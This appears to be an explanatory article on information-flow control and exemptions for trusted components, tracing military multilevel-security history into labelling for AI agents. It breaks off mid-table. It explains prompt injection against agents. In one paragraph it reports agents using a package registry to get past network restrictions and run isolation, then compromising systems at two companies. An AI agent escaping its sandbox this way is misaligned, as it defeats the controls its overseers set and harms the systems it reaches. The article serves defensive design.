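# Information-flow controls and exemptions for trusted components in AI agent systems

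## What information-flow control is and what it means to exempt a component

Information-flow control is a computer security technique that enforces rules on where data, and anything derived from it, may go. A system that uses it labels each piece of data, carries the label along as programs copy and combine the data, and blocks any action that would send the data where its label forbids. Researchers worked out the theory in the 1970s, and the first systems served mostly military customers. Companies such as Microsoft now apply it to AI agents, which may read confidential files and strangers' web pages in the same session and can act on both. An exemption allows a named component to move data in ways that the general rules forbid. Components that summarise, log, forward or approve things often seem to need one, and the security of the whole system then depends on how they behave.

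### Agents, sources and sinks

An AI agent is a model, usually a large language model, together with a scaffold, the ordinary software that builds the model's context (the text it reads), runs its tool calls and stores its memory. The model cannot open a file or send a message itself, so it writes a request, and the scaffold runs it and adds the result to the context. This loop repeats until the task ends. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes et al., 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to find mentions of an event in recent emails, summarize what happened and save the summary to a text file. The agent then makes calls that search the mailbox, fetch messages and write to the disk. In this example, the mailbox is a source, a place where data enters the agent, and the disk is a sink, a place the agent can send data to or act on.

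In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in data that an agent reads, and the model follows them. This works because the model receives the user's request and a stranger's email as one stream of tokens, with nothing that reliably marks which text it should treat as instructions.

Training models to resist such instructions helps. But persistent attackers have kept getting past that training, according to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper from researchers at Google, Nvidia and several universities. It proposes treating the model the way an operating system treats an unknown program, and enforcing security in the software outside it. Information-flow control suits this approach because the scaffold can compute and compare labels without using the model.

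### Opening a file and passing on its contents

Access control governs whether a user or program may open a file. Suppose a company keeps its list of planned redundancies in a file that only the head of personnel may open. She asks her agent to summarise the week's documents for a shared folder. The agent runs with her permissions, so it opens the list without breaking any rule, and it writes three lines about the redundancies into the summary. The list itself is still restricted, but everyone in the company can read the summary, and the access-control system has no record that the summary draws on the list. Under information-flow control, the list carries a label that restricts who may receive its contents. The summary inherits that label, so the system blocks the agent from writing it to the shared folder.

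*Lattice-Based Access Control Models* (Sandhu, 1993) gives a similar example with three users. Tom lets Dick read a confidential file but denies Harry access. Dick can copy the file and, as the creator of the copy, let Harry read it. Even if Dick is loyal, if he uses a text editor that Harry wrote, the editor can make the copy and give Harry access without Dick's knowledge. An agent acting on injected instructions is like that editor because it has an honest user's permissions but carries out someone else's orders.

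Williams (1992), in *A Guide to Understanding Security Modeling in Trusted Systems*, written for the US National Computer Security Center, calls such owner-controlled permissions "inherently loose" because they govern access to the file and not necessarily to the information in it. Permissions are still useful. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes access control as a gate that decides whether the agent may use a resource at all, and recommends flow labels as a further layer for what happens after access is granted.

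### Labels and the rule for derived data

A label marks data or a running component with its confidentiality, its integrity or both. A confidentiality label specifies who may learn the data, either as a level (public, confidential) or as a set of readers (Alice and Bob). An integrity label specifies how much the data's origin should be trusted, in the simplest case as trusted or untrusted.

The rule for combining labels comes from Dorothy Denning, then at Purdue University. Her 1976 paper *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* starts with a finite set of security classes, here called labels, and a relation between them. A → B means that information of class A may flow into an object of class B. Denning argued that this relation must have three properties for the policy to be consistent. A → A must hold for every class, since a program that copies a value onto itself leaks nothing. If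 A → B and B → C, then A → C must hold, or a program could do in two permitted steps what the policy forbids in one. If A → B and B → A, then A and B are the same class. A relation with these properties is a partial order. It is partial because some pairs of classes allow no flow in either direction, as with the salary records and the medical records in Sandhu's example of a personnel database.

A program may compute one value from two others, and the result needs a label as well. Denning wrote the combined class as A ⊕ B and required two things of it:

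- A → A ⊕ B and B → A ⊕ B;
- for any class C, if A → C and B → C, then A ⊕ B → C.

The first condition makes the result at least as restricted as each of its sources, and the second keeps it from being more restricted than that requires. Together they define the least upper bound of A and B. A finite partial order with a lowest class, in which every pair of classes has a least upper bound, is a lattice, which is where the paper gets its title. She argues for the first condition by pointing out that if a policy forbade c := a but permitted c := a + b, a program could copy a into c by setting b to zero and running the addition.

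A program that computes a value from a₁, …, aₙ and stores it in b is secure exactly when label(a₁) ⊕ … ⊕ label(aₙ) → label(b). If b has a fixed label, as a shared folder does, the system blocks any write that fails this condition. If b's label can change with its contents, as a scratch file's can, the system can raise that label instead.

When labels are sets of permitted readers, fewer readers means a higher label, and the least upper bound is the set of people who appear on every source's list. Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, a 2026 account of the company's prototypes for agents, describes an agent that handles unanswered email for a user, Alex. Priya has sent Alex a preview of the quarterly sales, and Marco, who is not yet allowed to see the figures, has also sent Alex a message. Once the agent has read both messages, any reply it generates has the readers {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex,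 Marco} = {Alex}, so the agent may not send it to Marco on its own authority. If Priya had copied Marco on her message, the reply's readers would have been {Alex, Marco} and the agent could have sent it to him.

Information can also flow without being copied. Denning's example is the statement "if a = 0 then b := 0". If b starts at a nonzero value, anyone who later reads b learns whether a was zero, even if the assignment never ran. Denning called this an implicit flow. Her rule covers it by requiring that the condition's label be allowed to flow to the label of anything the condition controls. Agents routinely produce implicit flows. For example, a web page can determine which of two harmless emails an agent sends, even though neither email contains any text from the page. Denning excluded covert channels, such as a program's effect on machine load, and Sandhu also puts them outside the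 scope of lattice models.

### Confidentiality and integrity together

In a simple policy, information is either public or confidential, and either trusted or untrusted. To protect confidentiality, the policy lets information flow from public to confidential but forbids the reverse, which would disclose confidential information. To protect integrity, it lets information flow from trusted to untrusted but forbids the reverse, because untrusted data could then influence something that people rely on. The two rules therefore work in opposite directions, with the first restricting what leaves the confidential class and the second restricting what enters the trusted class.

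| Label | Example | Labels it may flow into |
|---|---|---|
| public, trusted | the company's own published price list | all four |
| confidential, trusted | the payroll file | confidential trusted; confidential untrusted |
| public, untrusted | a stranger's web page | public untrusted; confidential untrusted |
| confidential, untrusted | notes drawn from the payroll file and the web page | confidential untrusted only |

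Neither the payroll file nor the web page may flow into the other. Data that combines them takes the more restrictive half of each label, so it is confidential and untrusted, the top of the lattice. One of Microsoft's cases involves this combination. A stranger opens an issue in a public code repository, asking for material from a private repository to be posted as a public comment. The issue is public and untrusted, and the private files are confidential. An agent that has read both has a confidential and untrusted context, so the policy forbids it from posting to a public channel. This block does not affect an agent that works only on public repositories or only on private ones.

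In the Biba model of integrity, trusted data is at the top and information flows down, while in the Bell-LaPadula model of confidentiality, information flows up. Sandhu points out that which end is called the top is only a convention, so inverting one ordering allows the two to be combined into a single lattice. Confidentiality and integrity still need separate labels, because if one label served for both, a program could read and write only data with exactly its own label, and no information would flow between classes.

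### Noninterference

The classic definition of a system without leaks is noninterference, which Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer introduced in *Security Policies and Security Models* (1982). It requires that changing the secret inputs not change the public outputs. SRI, the research institute where the theory originated, says that one domain does not interfere with another if none of its actions can influence the outputs that the other later sees. For a program s that turns a secret number into a public output, with the public inputs held fixed, the condition is s(m) = s(n) for all secrets m and n. The integrity version requires that changing the untrusted inputs not change the trusted outputs.

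Useful systems rarely meet this in full, since many of them exist to release some information. Sabelfeld and Sands observe in *Declassification* that a password check tells even an unsuccessful attacker that one guess was wrong. A statistics office may need to publish the average of a secret table of salaries, and an agent that books a meeting from a private calendar reveals that its owner is free at three on Tuesday. Hardware can also leak information. Sandhu describes a program that signals to another by taking up memory, and says covert channels can carry up to several million bits per second where nobody has tried to limit them.

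The condition can be weakened by a known amount. In one of Sabelfeld and Sands's examples, the program may reveal whether the secret is odd or even, so the requirement becomes s(m) = s(n) whenever m and n are both odd or both even. Revealing anything else about the secret still counts as a leak.

### Declassification and endorsement

Declassification is the deliberate release of data to readers its label would exclude, such as publishing an average salary. Sabelfeld and Sands ask whether an attacker can use the release mechanism to learn more than its designers intended. For example, someone who can request the average salary of a department of ten people, and then of nine of them, can calculate the tenth person's salary.

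Endorsement is the integrity counterpart of declassification. It is a deliberate decision to treat untrusted data as trusted for some purpose. A programmer who tells an agent to follow the installation steps on an outside website endorses that page for that task. A signature on the page could support the decision, but *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* warns that authentication shows where a text came from, not whether it is safe or correct.

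Integrity also matters to declassification, because if untrusted text can trigger a release, an attacker can cause one by prompt injection. Microsoft's sample policy for posting to a Teams channel therefore checks both the integrity and confidentiality labels. It permits the post if the agent made the request in a trusted context. Otherwise, it compares the channel's members with the message's permitted readers, and asks the user before posting if any member is not a permitted reader. Injected text cannot satisfy the trusted-context condition, but a model that makes a mistake in a trusted context may still post the message to people who should not see it.

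### Trusted, trustworthy and exempt

A system's trusted computing base is the set of components whose failure could break its security policy. For an agent with flow labels, *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* includes the host operating system, the sandbox, the policy, the reference monitor (which permits or rejects each action), the labels, and the code that propagates them. It excludes the model and most tools.

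Calling a component "trusted" means only that the system depends on it, not that it is trustworthy, which would mean it deserves that trust. A logging program that nobody has reviewed becomes trusted once someone lets it read everything and write to an outside server, but this makes it no more trustworthy. Christodorescu and colleagues consider a probabilistic model used as a trusted monitor. If it correctly denies forbidden requests 99% of the time, an attacker can still look for the 1% that it allows.

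An exemption puts a component into the trusted computing base. It is a standing permission, under which the component may make thousands of releases that nobody examines one by one, whereas declassification is a single release. An exemption also violates the transitivity that Denning's lattice requires. Sandhu describes a sanitising program that takes in secret material and passes a cleaned version to the public. The flows secret → sanitiser and sanitiser → public are allowed, but secret → public is not, which is impossible in a partial order. Designers usually handle such programs as exceptions outside the lattice, so a proof about the lattice does not cover them.

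Williams insists that exemptions are "not a license to violate policy". A print server has to save, label and print files at several levels of secrecy, so a rule that confines each program to one level cannot apply to it. The server must still never put a secret page into an unclassified print job, and without the automatic check, people have to establish by other means that it won't. Williams therefore takes the extent of a program's exemptions to indicate how much assurance is needed that the program is correct.

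### How strict rules lead to exemptions

If Alex's agent has read the sales figures and then drafts a note telling Marco that the meeting is on Thursday, the system labels the note {Alex} and holds it back, even though it contains no sales figures. The scaffold cannot determine which parts of the context shaped a sentence, so it treats all of them as having done so. Labels therefore grow more restrictive as a session goes on, which is called label creep. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* acknowledges that agents may have good reason to follow outside documentation or release selected sensitive information, and that conservative restrictions can stop them from doing so.

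Alex can approve each blocked reply by hand, or the developers can exempt a component. For example, they could treat a summariser's output as public even though it reads the whole inbox, and the blocked replies would go through again. Before the exemption, no sales figure could reach Marco by this route, whatever the summariser wrote, because the check depended only on labels. After the exemption, that holds only if the summariser never includes a figure in its output, whatever emails it reads, including any that an attacker wrote to make it leak one. If the summariser is a language model, the system again relies on a model's judgement, which the labels were meant to avoid.

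Security can come to depend on ordinary software in the same way. In the 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI had restricted its test agents' direct network connections and let them fetch software packages through a shared registry service. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* reports that this service could make outbound requests on the agents' behalf. The agents used it to reach arbitrary internet addresses. They could also write to it, and they used this to communicate between runs that should have been isolated from each other. They then compromised systems at both companies. The paper does not call the registry exempt, but the registry could make connections that the rules denied to the agents, and the isolation of every run depended on it.

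## What classification-based systems showed about trusted programs

Most of the evidence about exemptions comes from military systems. Their designers tried to enforce flow rules on every program but kept finding programs that could not work under the rules.

### ADEPT-50 and the high-water mark

The System Development Corporation, a non-profit company in Santa Monica, built ADEPT-50 in 1967 and 1968 so that people with different clearances could share one IBM mainframe. Its designer, Clark Weissman, in *Security controls in the ADEPT-50 time-sharing system* (1969), explains how it labelled files. Every file had a level, from Unclassified to Top Secret, and a set of compartments, which restrict a file to people cleared for a particular project or area. The system kept a running record of both for each user's session. When the session opened a file f, the record changed as follows:

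- level := max(level, level of f)
- compartments := compartments ∪ compartments of f

Any file that the session then created took the recorded level and compartments as its label. Weissman called this record a high-water mark, after the ring that bathwater leaves on a tub. It is Denning's least upper bound of the labels on everything the session has read. A similar rule stopped Alex's agent from telling Marco about the Thursday meeting.

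The mark could only rise during a session, and Weissman conceded that it "tends to overclassify" files created late in one. If someone opened a Secret report in the morning and typed a cleaning rota in the afternoon, the rota would be marked Secret. Marvin Schaefer worked for the same company and commuted to the Pentagon every week to support the database software that ran on ADEPT-50. In *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?*, he recalls that the worst problem was that people would create or change a file, close it, and find that they could no longer open it. The system also restricted the file to people who were on the access lists of all the files the session had open, so its own list soon shrank to one name.

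Some of ADEPT-50's own programs already worked outside the ordinary checks. The debugger ran with a key that opened all of memory, so the hardware could not stop it from showing one user another user's data. The debugger itself checked that each address a user requested was inside that user's program. A few system files, including the one that held passwords and clearances, could be opened only by programs on a short list, which the developers had compiled into the file-handling code.

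### Bell and LaPadula's trusted subjects

ADEPT-50 was vulnerable to Trojan horses, according to *Multilevel Security*, a textbook chapter written in 2007. A Trojan horse is a program that does something its user does not know about, like the text editor Harry wrote in Sandhu's example. An uncleared programmer might leave one where a colleague with a Secret clearance will run it, then collect the Secret files it copies. The discovery that the Pentagon's worldwide command and control system was vulnerable to such attacks caused a serious scare, and for a time only people with Top Secret clearance could use it.

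Elliott Bell and Leonard LaPadula, at the MITRE Corporation, published a model between 1973 and 1976 that was meant to stop this. It has subjects, which are users or the programs running for them, and objects, such as files. A subject has a fixed clearance and a current level, which may be lower than the clearance. Rushby (1986), in *The Bell and La Padula Security Model*, restates the two main rules in modern notation, where ≥ means "at least as high as":

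- **Simple security property.** If subject u can observe object n, then clearance(u) ≥ classification(n).
- **\*-property** (pronounced "star property"). If an untrusted subject u can alter n, then classification(n) ≥ level(u). If it can observe n, then level(u) ≥ classification(n).

The first rule already applied to paper documents. It doesn't stop the Trojan horse, which reads only what its user may read. The second rule does, because the two inequalities together imply that anything an untrusted subject can alter is classified at least as high as anything it can observe at the same time. An untrusted program that is reading Secret files therefore cannot write to an Unclassified one, regardless of who wrote the program or what its user intended.

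The word "untrusted" in the second rule creates the exemption. The model designates some subjects as trusted, and these may write below their own level, although the simple security property still limits what they read. Bell, in *Concerning “Modeling” of Computer Security* (1988), says that trusted subjects were added to the model after difficulties with MITRE's own prototype of a secure Unix system, where the original \*-property had proved too simple.

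### The print spooler

*Design and Verification of Secure Systems* (Rushby, 1981) uses a print spooler to show how an ordinary program ends up exempt from information-flow controls. The spooler stores documents in files until the printer is free, then needs to read those files and delete them.

Suppose the spooler and all its files are classified at the highest level, Top Secret. This satisfies the \*-property, because people at lower levels may write upward into the spool. But someone working at Unclassified cannot look at her own file in the queue, even to find out whether it has printed.

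For this reason, designers usually gave each spool file the level of its owner. The spooler still has to read all of the files, and an untrusted subject can only read at or below its current level. It therefore has to run at Top Secret, where it can read everything but can't alter anything classified lower. Deleting a file counts as altering it, so the spooler can't delete an Unclassified file after printing it, and used files pile up on the disk. The usual solution was to make the spooler a trusted process and let it violate the \*-property.

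Without the rule, a dishonest spooler could leak Top Secret data to an Unclassified accomplice one bit at a time, by deleting some used files promptly and leaving others. But the exemption allowed far more than the spooler needed. The spooler only had to delete files it had finished printing, yet as a trusted subject it could write anything to any lower file. A bug in the spooler could now put Top Secret pages where anyone could read them, which the \*-property had previously made impossible.

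### KSOS and the ACCAT Guard

In the 1970s, researchers hoped to put everything that mattered for security into a small core of the operating system called a security kernel. If they could prove the kernel secure, no other software could break the security policy. KSOS, a secure version of Unix, took this approach with a kernel that enforced Bell and LaPadula's rules.

KSOS also had trusted processes. In a passage that Rushby quotes, its developers list routine programs such as printer spoolers, programs that back up and restore files, and parts of the interface to a packet-switched network. A restore program, for example, may read a tape that holds both Secret and Unclassified files, and it has to write the Unclassified ones back as Unclassified. This is a downward write, so it conflicts with the same rule as the spooler does. The developers thought the need for trusted processes came from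 a mismatch between an idealised policy and what users needed in practice, not from a fault in their kernel.

The ACCAT Guard, which ran on the KSOS kernel, is a more extreme case. It passed messages between a highly classified system and a less classified one. Messages going up passed freely. The Guard showed each downward message to a human Security Watch Officer, who decided whether to declassify and release it. The kernel permitted only upward flow, so every downward transfer had to go through trusted processes designed to bypass that rule. The kernel therefore did not control the transfers that could leak classified information.

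Carl Landwehr, whom Rushby quotes, reported that verifying the Guard's trusted processes "has consumed far more resources than originally planned". Rushby was not surprised, and he doubted that the kernel had made the Guard any more secure or easier to verify.

### What a trusted program has to satisfy

Researchers decided early how carefully to examine exempt programs. A 1972 planning study for the US Air Force, which Schaefer quotes, required the mechanism that checks accesses to be tamper-proof, always in use, and small enough to analyse and test completely. If a system suspended the checks for certain programs, those programs counted as part of the security apparatus and also had to be tamper-proof and small enough to analyse.

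Nobody had settled what properties to check trusted programs for. Landwehr objected that Bell and LaPadula's final version included trusted processes but no technique for establishing when a process may be trusted. An ordinary program can be checked against the \*-property, but a trusted program is exempt from it, and the model provides no substitute. Rushby lists some requirements for a secure printing service: it must print the right classification on each header page, must not print parts of one job inside another, and must not feed one user's input back to another. None of these follows from the two rules, so someone has to work them out for that program, and then work out the requirements for the restore program and the network code. Even if all this were done, there was no theory of how properties proved of the trusted processes combined with those proved of the kernel.

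A trusted program can meet its specification and still leak information. Rushby describes an attack, which he credits to T. Taylor, that exploits one of the model's rules for changing a file's classification. While a trusted program is copying one Confidential file into another, a second program raises the source file's label to Secret and writes Secret material into it. The trusted program, working as its designers intended, copies that material into the Confidential file. If the copying program had been untrusted, the system would have refused to change the label, because the program would then have been reading Secret and writing Confidential. The exemption also removed this protection, and the people who validated the program may never have considered that a label could change while it was running. The system can prevent the attack by refusing to relabel any file that a program has open.

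### System Z

John McLean, of the US Naval Research Laboratory, found a different gap. His 1987 paper *Reasoning About Security Models* describes an imaginary system called System Z. It starts in a secure state, and its only operation is to respond to any access request by downgrading every subject and object to the lowest level and granting the request.

Each state that follows is secure by Bell and LaPadula's definition, because everything has the same level and so nobody can read above their clearance or write below their level. The system also satisfies the model's central theorem, under which a system is secure if it begins in a secure state and every step leads to another secure state. Since everybody can nonetheless read everything, McLean concluded that no definition of security could be adequate if it covered only states and not how the system moved between them.

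Bell agreed that System Z met the definition but denied that this was a flaw. He argued that the model covered three aspects of security and had never been presented as covering all of them. Anyone who wanted to exclude System Z could add a principle called tranquility. Under strong tranquility, the labels on objects never change after the system starts, while under weak tranquility they change only when a subject authorized to change them explicitly requests it.

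Bell also gave a legitimate use for mass downgrading. Soldiers serving as forward observers may carry a computer on their backs and need to destroy its contents before they are captured. The machine overwrites all its files and then marks them Unclassified. Bell wrote that many accredited systems had such a function.

McLean had already considered tranquility. He pointed out that the 1976 version of the model did not mention the principle and that one of the model's own rules broke it. Bell found the principle in the first volume, from 1973, so they were partly arguing about different documents. But both accepted that a practical system must let some labels change. Under weak tranquility, anyone authorized to change a label can relabel information and then release it without breaking the \*-property. System Z needs no trusted subjects, so a review of exemptions that only lists trusted subjects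 would find nothing wrong with it. The review also has to cover everything that can set or change a label.

### Integrity rules had the same problem

The systems described so far protect secrets. Ken Biba's 1975 model reverses their rules to protect integrity, so a subject may not read data of lower integrity or write to data of higher integrity. *Multilevel Security* says that many real systems follow similar rules, though their builders had often never heard of Biba. For example, a railway's passenger information system may take data from the signalling system but must not affect it. The chapter also finds that Biba's model needs many exceptions in practice, as Bell and LaPadula's does, and has no effective way to confine the resulting trusted subjects. Type enforcement, an alternative that ties each program to particular kinds of data, was developed partly in response to this problem.

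LOMAC, an extension to Linux, applied a two-level version of Biba's model in which system files were high and the network was low. As soon as a program received network traffic, LOMAC lowered the program's level. Even if the traffic contained an attack that opened a command shell with full administrator rights, the shell could not change the password file. This is close to what an agent needs after it reads a stranger's web page. But several system tasks, including logging, became awkward and required trusted code. The chapter does not explain why. For logging, the likely reason is that a logger has to record what low programs do in a log that those programs cannot alter, so it reads low and writes high.

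Microsoft used part of Biba's model in Windows Vista, which had four integrity levels: Low, Medium, High and System. Critical system files were at System, most other files were at Medium, and Internet Explorer ran at Low. Programs could not write to anything above their own level, so an attacker who took over the browser should not have been able to change system files.

Microsoft dropped the other half, the rule against reading down. A word processor running at Medium could therefore open a file from the internet and still write to everything else at Medium. Keeping the rule would have meant lowering the word processor's level, as LOMAC did, or making it a trusted program. Without the rule, Microsoft needed no list of exempt programs because every program was exempt. Users could also raise the level of downloaded content, and the chapter warns that frequent requests to do so might train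 them to do the same for viruses.

### Floating labels in Compartmented Mode Workstations

Intelligence analysts read Top Secret material, such as decrypted messages, and write Secret reports for political leaders and officers in the field. Compartmented Mode Workstations were meant to let them do both on one screen. John Woodward proposed a policy of floating labels for these machines, in which the label on a piece of information rose when material with a higher classification went into it.

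According to *Multilevel Security*, the policy failed because nobody could find a workable rate for raising labels. Labels rose too far and too fast when the system tracked flows correctly, and slowing the rise meant missing some of the flows that a malicious program could use. No setting in between fixes this because the system cannot determine which inputs shaped a given sentence, which is also why labels creep in an agent's session.

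Rising labels also break software. The chapter describes a process that has read files marked Secret and Crypto and writes temporary files with the same marking. When it then opens a file marked Top Secret Daffodil, it can no longer write to its own temporary files. Most applications had to be changed to handle losing access mid-transaction. Without a lot of care, either everything ends up in the highest compartment or the system splits into thousands of compartments that cannot communicate.

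Commercial workstations did more to keep levels apart than to help people share between them. An analyst could open Top Secret and Secret windows together and paste from Secret into Top Secret, but not the other way, even though her job was to turn Top Secret documents into Secret ones. The chapter's example of a trusted subject is a word processor that helps an analyst edit a Top Secret document down to Secret, so she relies on an exempt program where the labels stop being useful.

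### Rushby's alternative

Rushby blamed the problem on the idea that a kernel should impose a single policy on the whole system, and he did not think better trusted processes would solve it. He argued that a spooler and a message guard do different jobs, so each needs its own security rules, even when the whole system has to enforce one policy towards the outside world.

His design begins with separate machines. Each user has a private computer, with one line to a shared file server and no lines to other users. The file server runs a single program, which enforces the multilevel policy on files. The private computers need no checks because they have no other way to reach each other. A print server is also a separate machine. If it has to delete files at every level after printing them, the file server offers that service only to the print server.

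Rushby's more detailed example is a device that sits between a computer and a network and encrypts whatever the computer sends. The software on the computer's side, called red, handles unencrypted data. The software on the network's side, called black, should receive user data only in encrypted form. Red sends this data to black through an encryption unit. But black also needs packet headers in readable form, so red needs a second line to black that bypasses the encryption.

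That bypass is the risky channel, because red could send user data through it. The red software was too large and complex to verify, so Rushby put a small program, the censor, on the bypass. The censor rigidly checks that the traffic looks like legitimate protocol messages and not like raw user data. It is the only software in the device that performs a security-critical task. Red is much like the model in an AI agent, in that nobody can prove it is safe, so the design limits where its output can go.

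Buying a separate computer for each component was usually too expensive. Rushby therefore proposed a separation kernel, which runs all the components on one machine as if each had its own. The kernel provides the permitted channels and has no rules about classification levels, so no component needs an exemption from it. The Royal Signals and Radar Establishment in Britain had already built one for a PDP-11/34 minicomputer, and it occupied about 5,000 words of memory. Each component had a fixed area of memory and its own devices, and ran until it gave up the processor.

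To prove that such a kernel has no hidden channels, Rushby first removes the permitted ones. If two components communicate through a shared object X, he gives one of them X₁ and the other X₂, so that the line between them is cut. It then remains to show that they are completely isolated. Suppose that an operation on red's behalf takes the machine from state s to state t. Two of the conditions are:

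- red(t) is the state that red's own private machine would have reached;
- black(s) = black(t).

Here red(s) and black(s) are the parts of state s visible to the red and black components. Further conditions cover input and output devices and the choice of the next operation. If all the conditions hold once the lines are cut, X was the only channel.

### How much the single policy explains

The ACCAT Guard fits Rushby's diagnosis well. Information flowed through it in two directions with different requirements, and its kernel had a rule for only one. Later experience with encryption devices also supports him. Blacker, a series of such devices that entered service in 1989, was designed around classification levels. According to *Multilevel Security*, the main lesson from Blacker was that administrative traffic was extremely difficult to fit into such a model. The headers on Rushby's bypass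 are roughly this kind of traffic.

The single policy seems to explain why the print spooler's exemption was so broad, but not why the spooler needed special treatment. In Rushby's design, the print server still needs a permission that other components lack, because it has to delete files at every level. That permission is much narrower than the earlier exemption, since it covers only deletion and not writing in general.

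Rushby's diagnosis does not explain the trouble with ADEPT-50 or with floating labels. Both suffered from label creep, and giving each component its own policy would not have fixed that. It also does not solve the problem of deliberate release. People usually have to move some material between levels to get their work done, and *Multilevel Security* says that managing the interfaces between levels is often the hardest problem. Rushby's design makes that interface a visible component with a specification, but a person or a program there still has to decide what may pass.

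Rushby recommended his approach mainly for small, special-purpose systems, and the British kernel ran a fixed set of programs. He admitted that a radical redesign was hard to adopt for general-purpose systems, which usually had to imitate an existing system. But parts of the idea spread as hardware became cheaper. The US Naval Research Laboratory built the Pump, which sends data from a low system to a high one. The high system has to acknowledge what it receives, and each acknowledgement sends a little information back down, so the Pump buffers the acknowledgements and randomises their timing to limit how much information they can carry. Each system handles only one level and can run on ordinary commercial hardware.

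### What the design still has to trust

A separation kernel removes exemptions from the kernel's rules, but the system still has a trusted computing base, which includes the kernel, the hardware, the list of permitted channels, the encryption unit, the file and print servers, and whatever identifies users to those servers. Hardware was already a problem in 1981. Devices that write directly to memory bypass the processor's memory protection, so the British designers banned them from the machine. That would be hard to do on a modern computer, and *Multilevel Security* notes that it is hard even to find out what a graphics card does.

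The censor checks whether traffic looks like protocol messages, so red can still hide information in messages that look normal, for example by choosing among several valid headers. Rushby claimed only that a fairly simple censor could reduce such leakage to an acceptable level. Someone has to decide what level is acceptable and measure whether the censor achieves it.

Components that are secure one at a time may also be insecure together. *Multilevel Security* gives the example of a device with two secret inputs, H₁ and H₂. It combines them with a random key R and sends the result to a public output:

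L = H₁ ⊕ H₂ ⊕ R

Here ⊕ is the exclusive-or operation on bits, not Denning's symbol for combining labels. The device also sends R to a secret output, H₃. Because R is random and secret, L on its own reveals nothing about the inputs, and the device is provably secure. But if someone connects H₃ back to H₂, then H₂ = R, the two copies of R cancel, and L = H₁. The device now publishes its secret input, even though the added connection runs from one secret port to another.

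## Labelling the data an agent reads

Every check in an information-flow system compares labels, so a wrong label on incoming data leads to a wrong decision even if everything else works. Developers therefore start by listing everything the agent can read and everything it can send data to or act on.

### Listing sources and sinks

FIDES is an experimental feature of Microsoft's Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents, that adds information-flow control. Microsoft explains it with an agent that sorts the issues people open in a GitHub code repository. The agent has four tools:

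| Tool | Role | Label or limit |
|---|---|---|
| read an issue | source | untrusted; public or private, like the repository |
| read a file | source | trusted and private |
| post a comment | sink | accepts only public data |
| write a file | sink | refuses to run in an untrusted context |

Strangers can write issues, so once the agent has read one, it needs a person's approval to write a file. The files may include passwords, so the agent also needs approval to post a comment after reading one.

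Some sinks are easy to miss. A web search brings data in, but it also sends the search company any confidential text in the query. A chat window may load a link whose address contains stolen data, and Microsoft suggests treating links to unapproved hosts as public channels. The agent's reply is also a sink. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries (2026)* labels reply channels by audience, so a public chat is allowed to receive less than a chat for signed-in staff.

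One tool can also be a source and a sink in the same call. *APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026), which describes a flow-control system for agents, gives the example of a tool that reads a confidential ledger and emails it to someone outside the company. A system that checks only what the agent read before the call would allow the email, because the agent had not yet read anything confidential. The list therefore has to record what each tool will read as well as where it sends data.

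Willison (2025) recommends a scheme by Tim Kellogg for a quick first pass. It marks a tool red if it exposes the agent to untrusted instructions and blue if it can do something an attacker should not be able to trigger. The agent avoids mixing the two colours. The scheme has no separate mark for confidential data, so it can't replace confidentiality labels.

### Levels and reader sets

FIDES has three confidentiality levels: public, private and user identity, which covers credentials, personal details and similar data. Levels are easy to assign and compare. They work well when everyone cleared for a level may see everything at that level. For example, they suit the issue-sorting agent if it only has to keep staff material away from the public.

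They work badly for Alex's mailbox. Priya's preview of the sales figures and Marco's message are both internal mail, so both would be labelled private. Marco is an employee, so he could receive anything private, including the figures. Reader sets avoid this because each message has its own list of permitted readers, and a reply drawn from both messages may go only to people on both lists. Here that is only Alex. If Priya had copied Marco on her message, the reply could go to him as well. It still couldn't go to Priya, because she never received Marco's message.

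The sales figures are the same in both cases, and only the address line differs. Nobody has to judge how sensitive the figures are, because the labels record who each sender chose to share them with. But if Priya copied Marco by mistake, the labels would still permit the reply.

Reader sets work well for mail, shared documents and chats, where the software already stores a list of who has access. The system has to look these lists up. If the staff directory returns a wrong result, the system makes a wrong decision, so Kravchenko and colleagues count such lookups as part of the trusted computing base.

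GitHub's server for agents labels data as private without listing who can read it. When the agent tries to send the data somewhere, the agent's software queries GitHub for the list of readers, so it has to record which repository the data came from. If the software treats "private" as a single level shared by all private repositories, text from one can end up in another that has different collaborators.

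### How labels reach the agent

Many agents get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets a scaffold find and call tools run by separate programs, called servers. MCP messages have a field named `_meta` for extra information, and Microsoft's prototypes put labels there. The server labels each result, and the scaffold attaches labels to the calls it makes afterwards. Older scaffolds ignore the field, so they keep working but get no protection from the labels.

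A label can apply to a single field, and it then covers everything nested inside that field. In Microsoft's example, a request to post in a Teams channel is labelled untrusted and public as a whole, but the message text has its own label, which marks it as trusted and readable by two named people. The policy can then compare those two people with the channel's members.

Most servers don't send labels yet. Many do publish annotations, which are four yes-or-no hints about each tool: whether it only reads, whether its changes can destroy something, whether repeating a call is safe, and whether it deals with the outside world. Microsoft proposes deriving rules from these hints:

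- Allow a read-only tool that stays inside a closed system.
- Allow a read-only tool that reaches outside only if all its arguments are public.
- Ask the user before running a destructive tool.
- Assume that a tool's arguments may have flowed into its result. Also label the result untrusted if the tool reaches outside, and private if it requires a login.

The hints are too vague to give reliable labels. The Model Context Protocol project (2026) points out that "external" might mean outside the company network or outside the user's own machine. A developer could reasonably mark a tool that reads the company's mail server as closed, and strangers' emails would then arrive without the untrusted label.

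Many tools have no hints. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) surveyed 98,291 tools on servers reachable over the internet in July 2026 and found that 26.0% had no annotations. One publisher, which fills in all four hints on every tool, accounted for 45.0% of the sample. Without that publisher's tools, the share with no annotations was 47.2%. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (Afsar, 2026) sampled servers that run on the user's own machine and found no annotations on 58.8% of 2,766 tools. On each of these servers, either all of the tools had annotations or none did.

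### Who assigns the labels

Whoever assigns the labels joins the trusted computing base, because the system has no other way to know where data came from or who may see it. The GitHub server shows how difficult the job is. Microsoft's summary is that the server labels files and issues from public repositories public and untrusted, and those from private repositories private and trusted. The server's documentation on pkg.go.dev, a reference site for software written in the Go language, gives more detailed rules:

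| Data | Integrity | Confidentiality |
|---|---|---|
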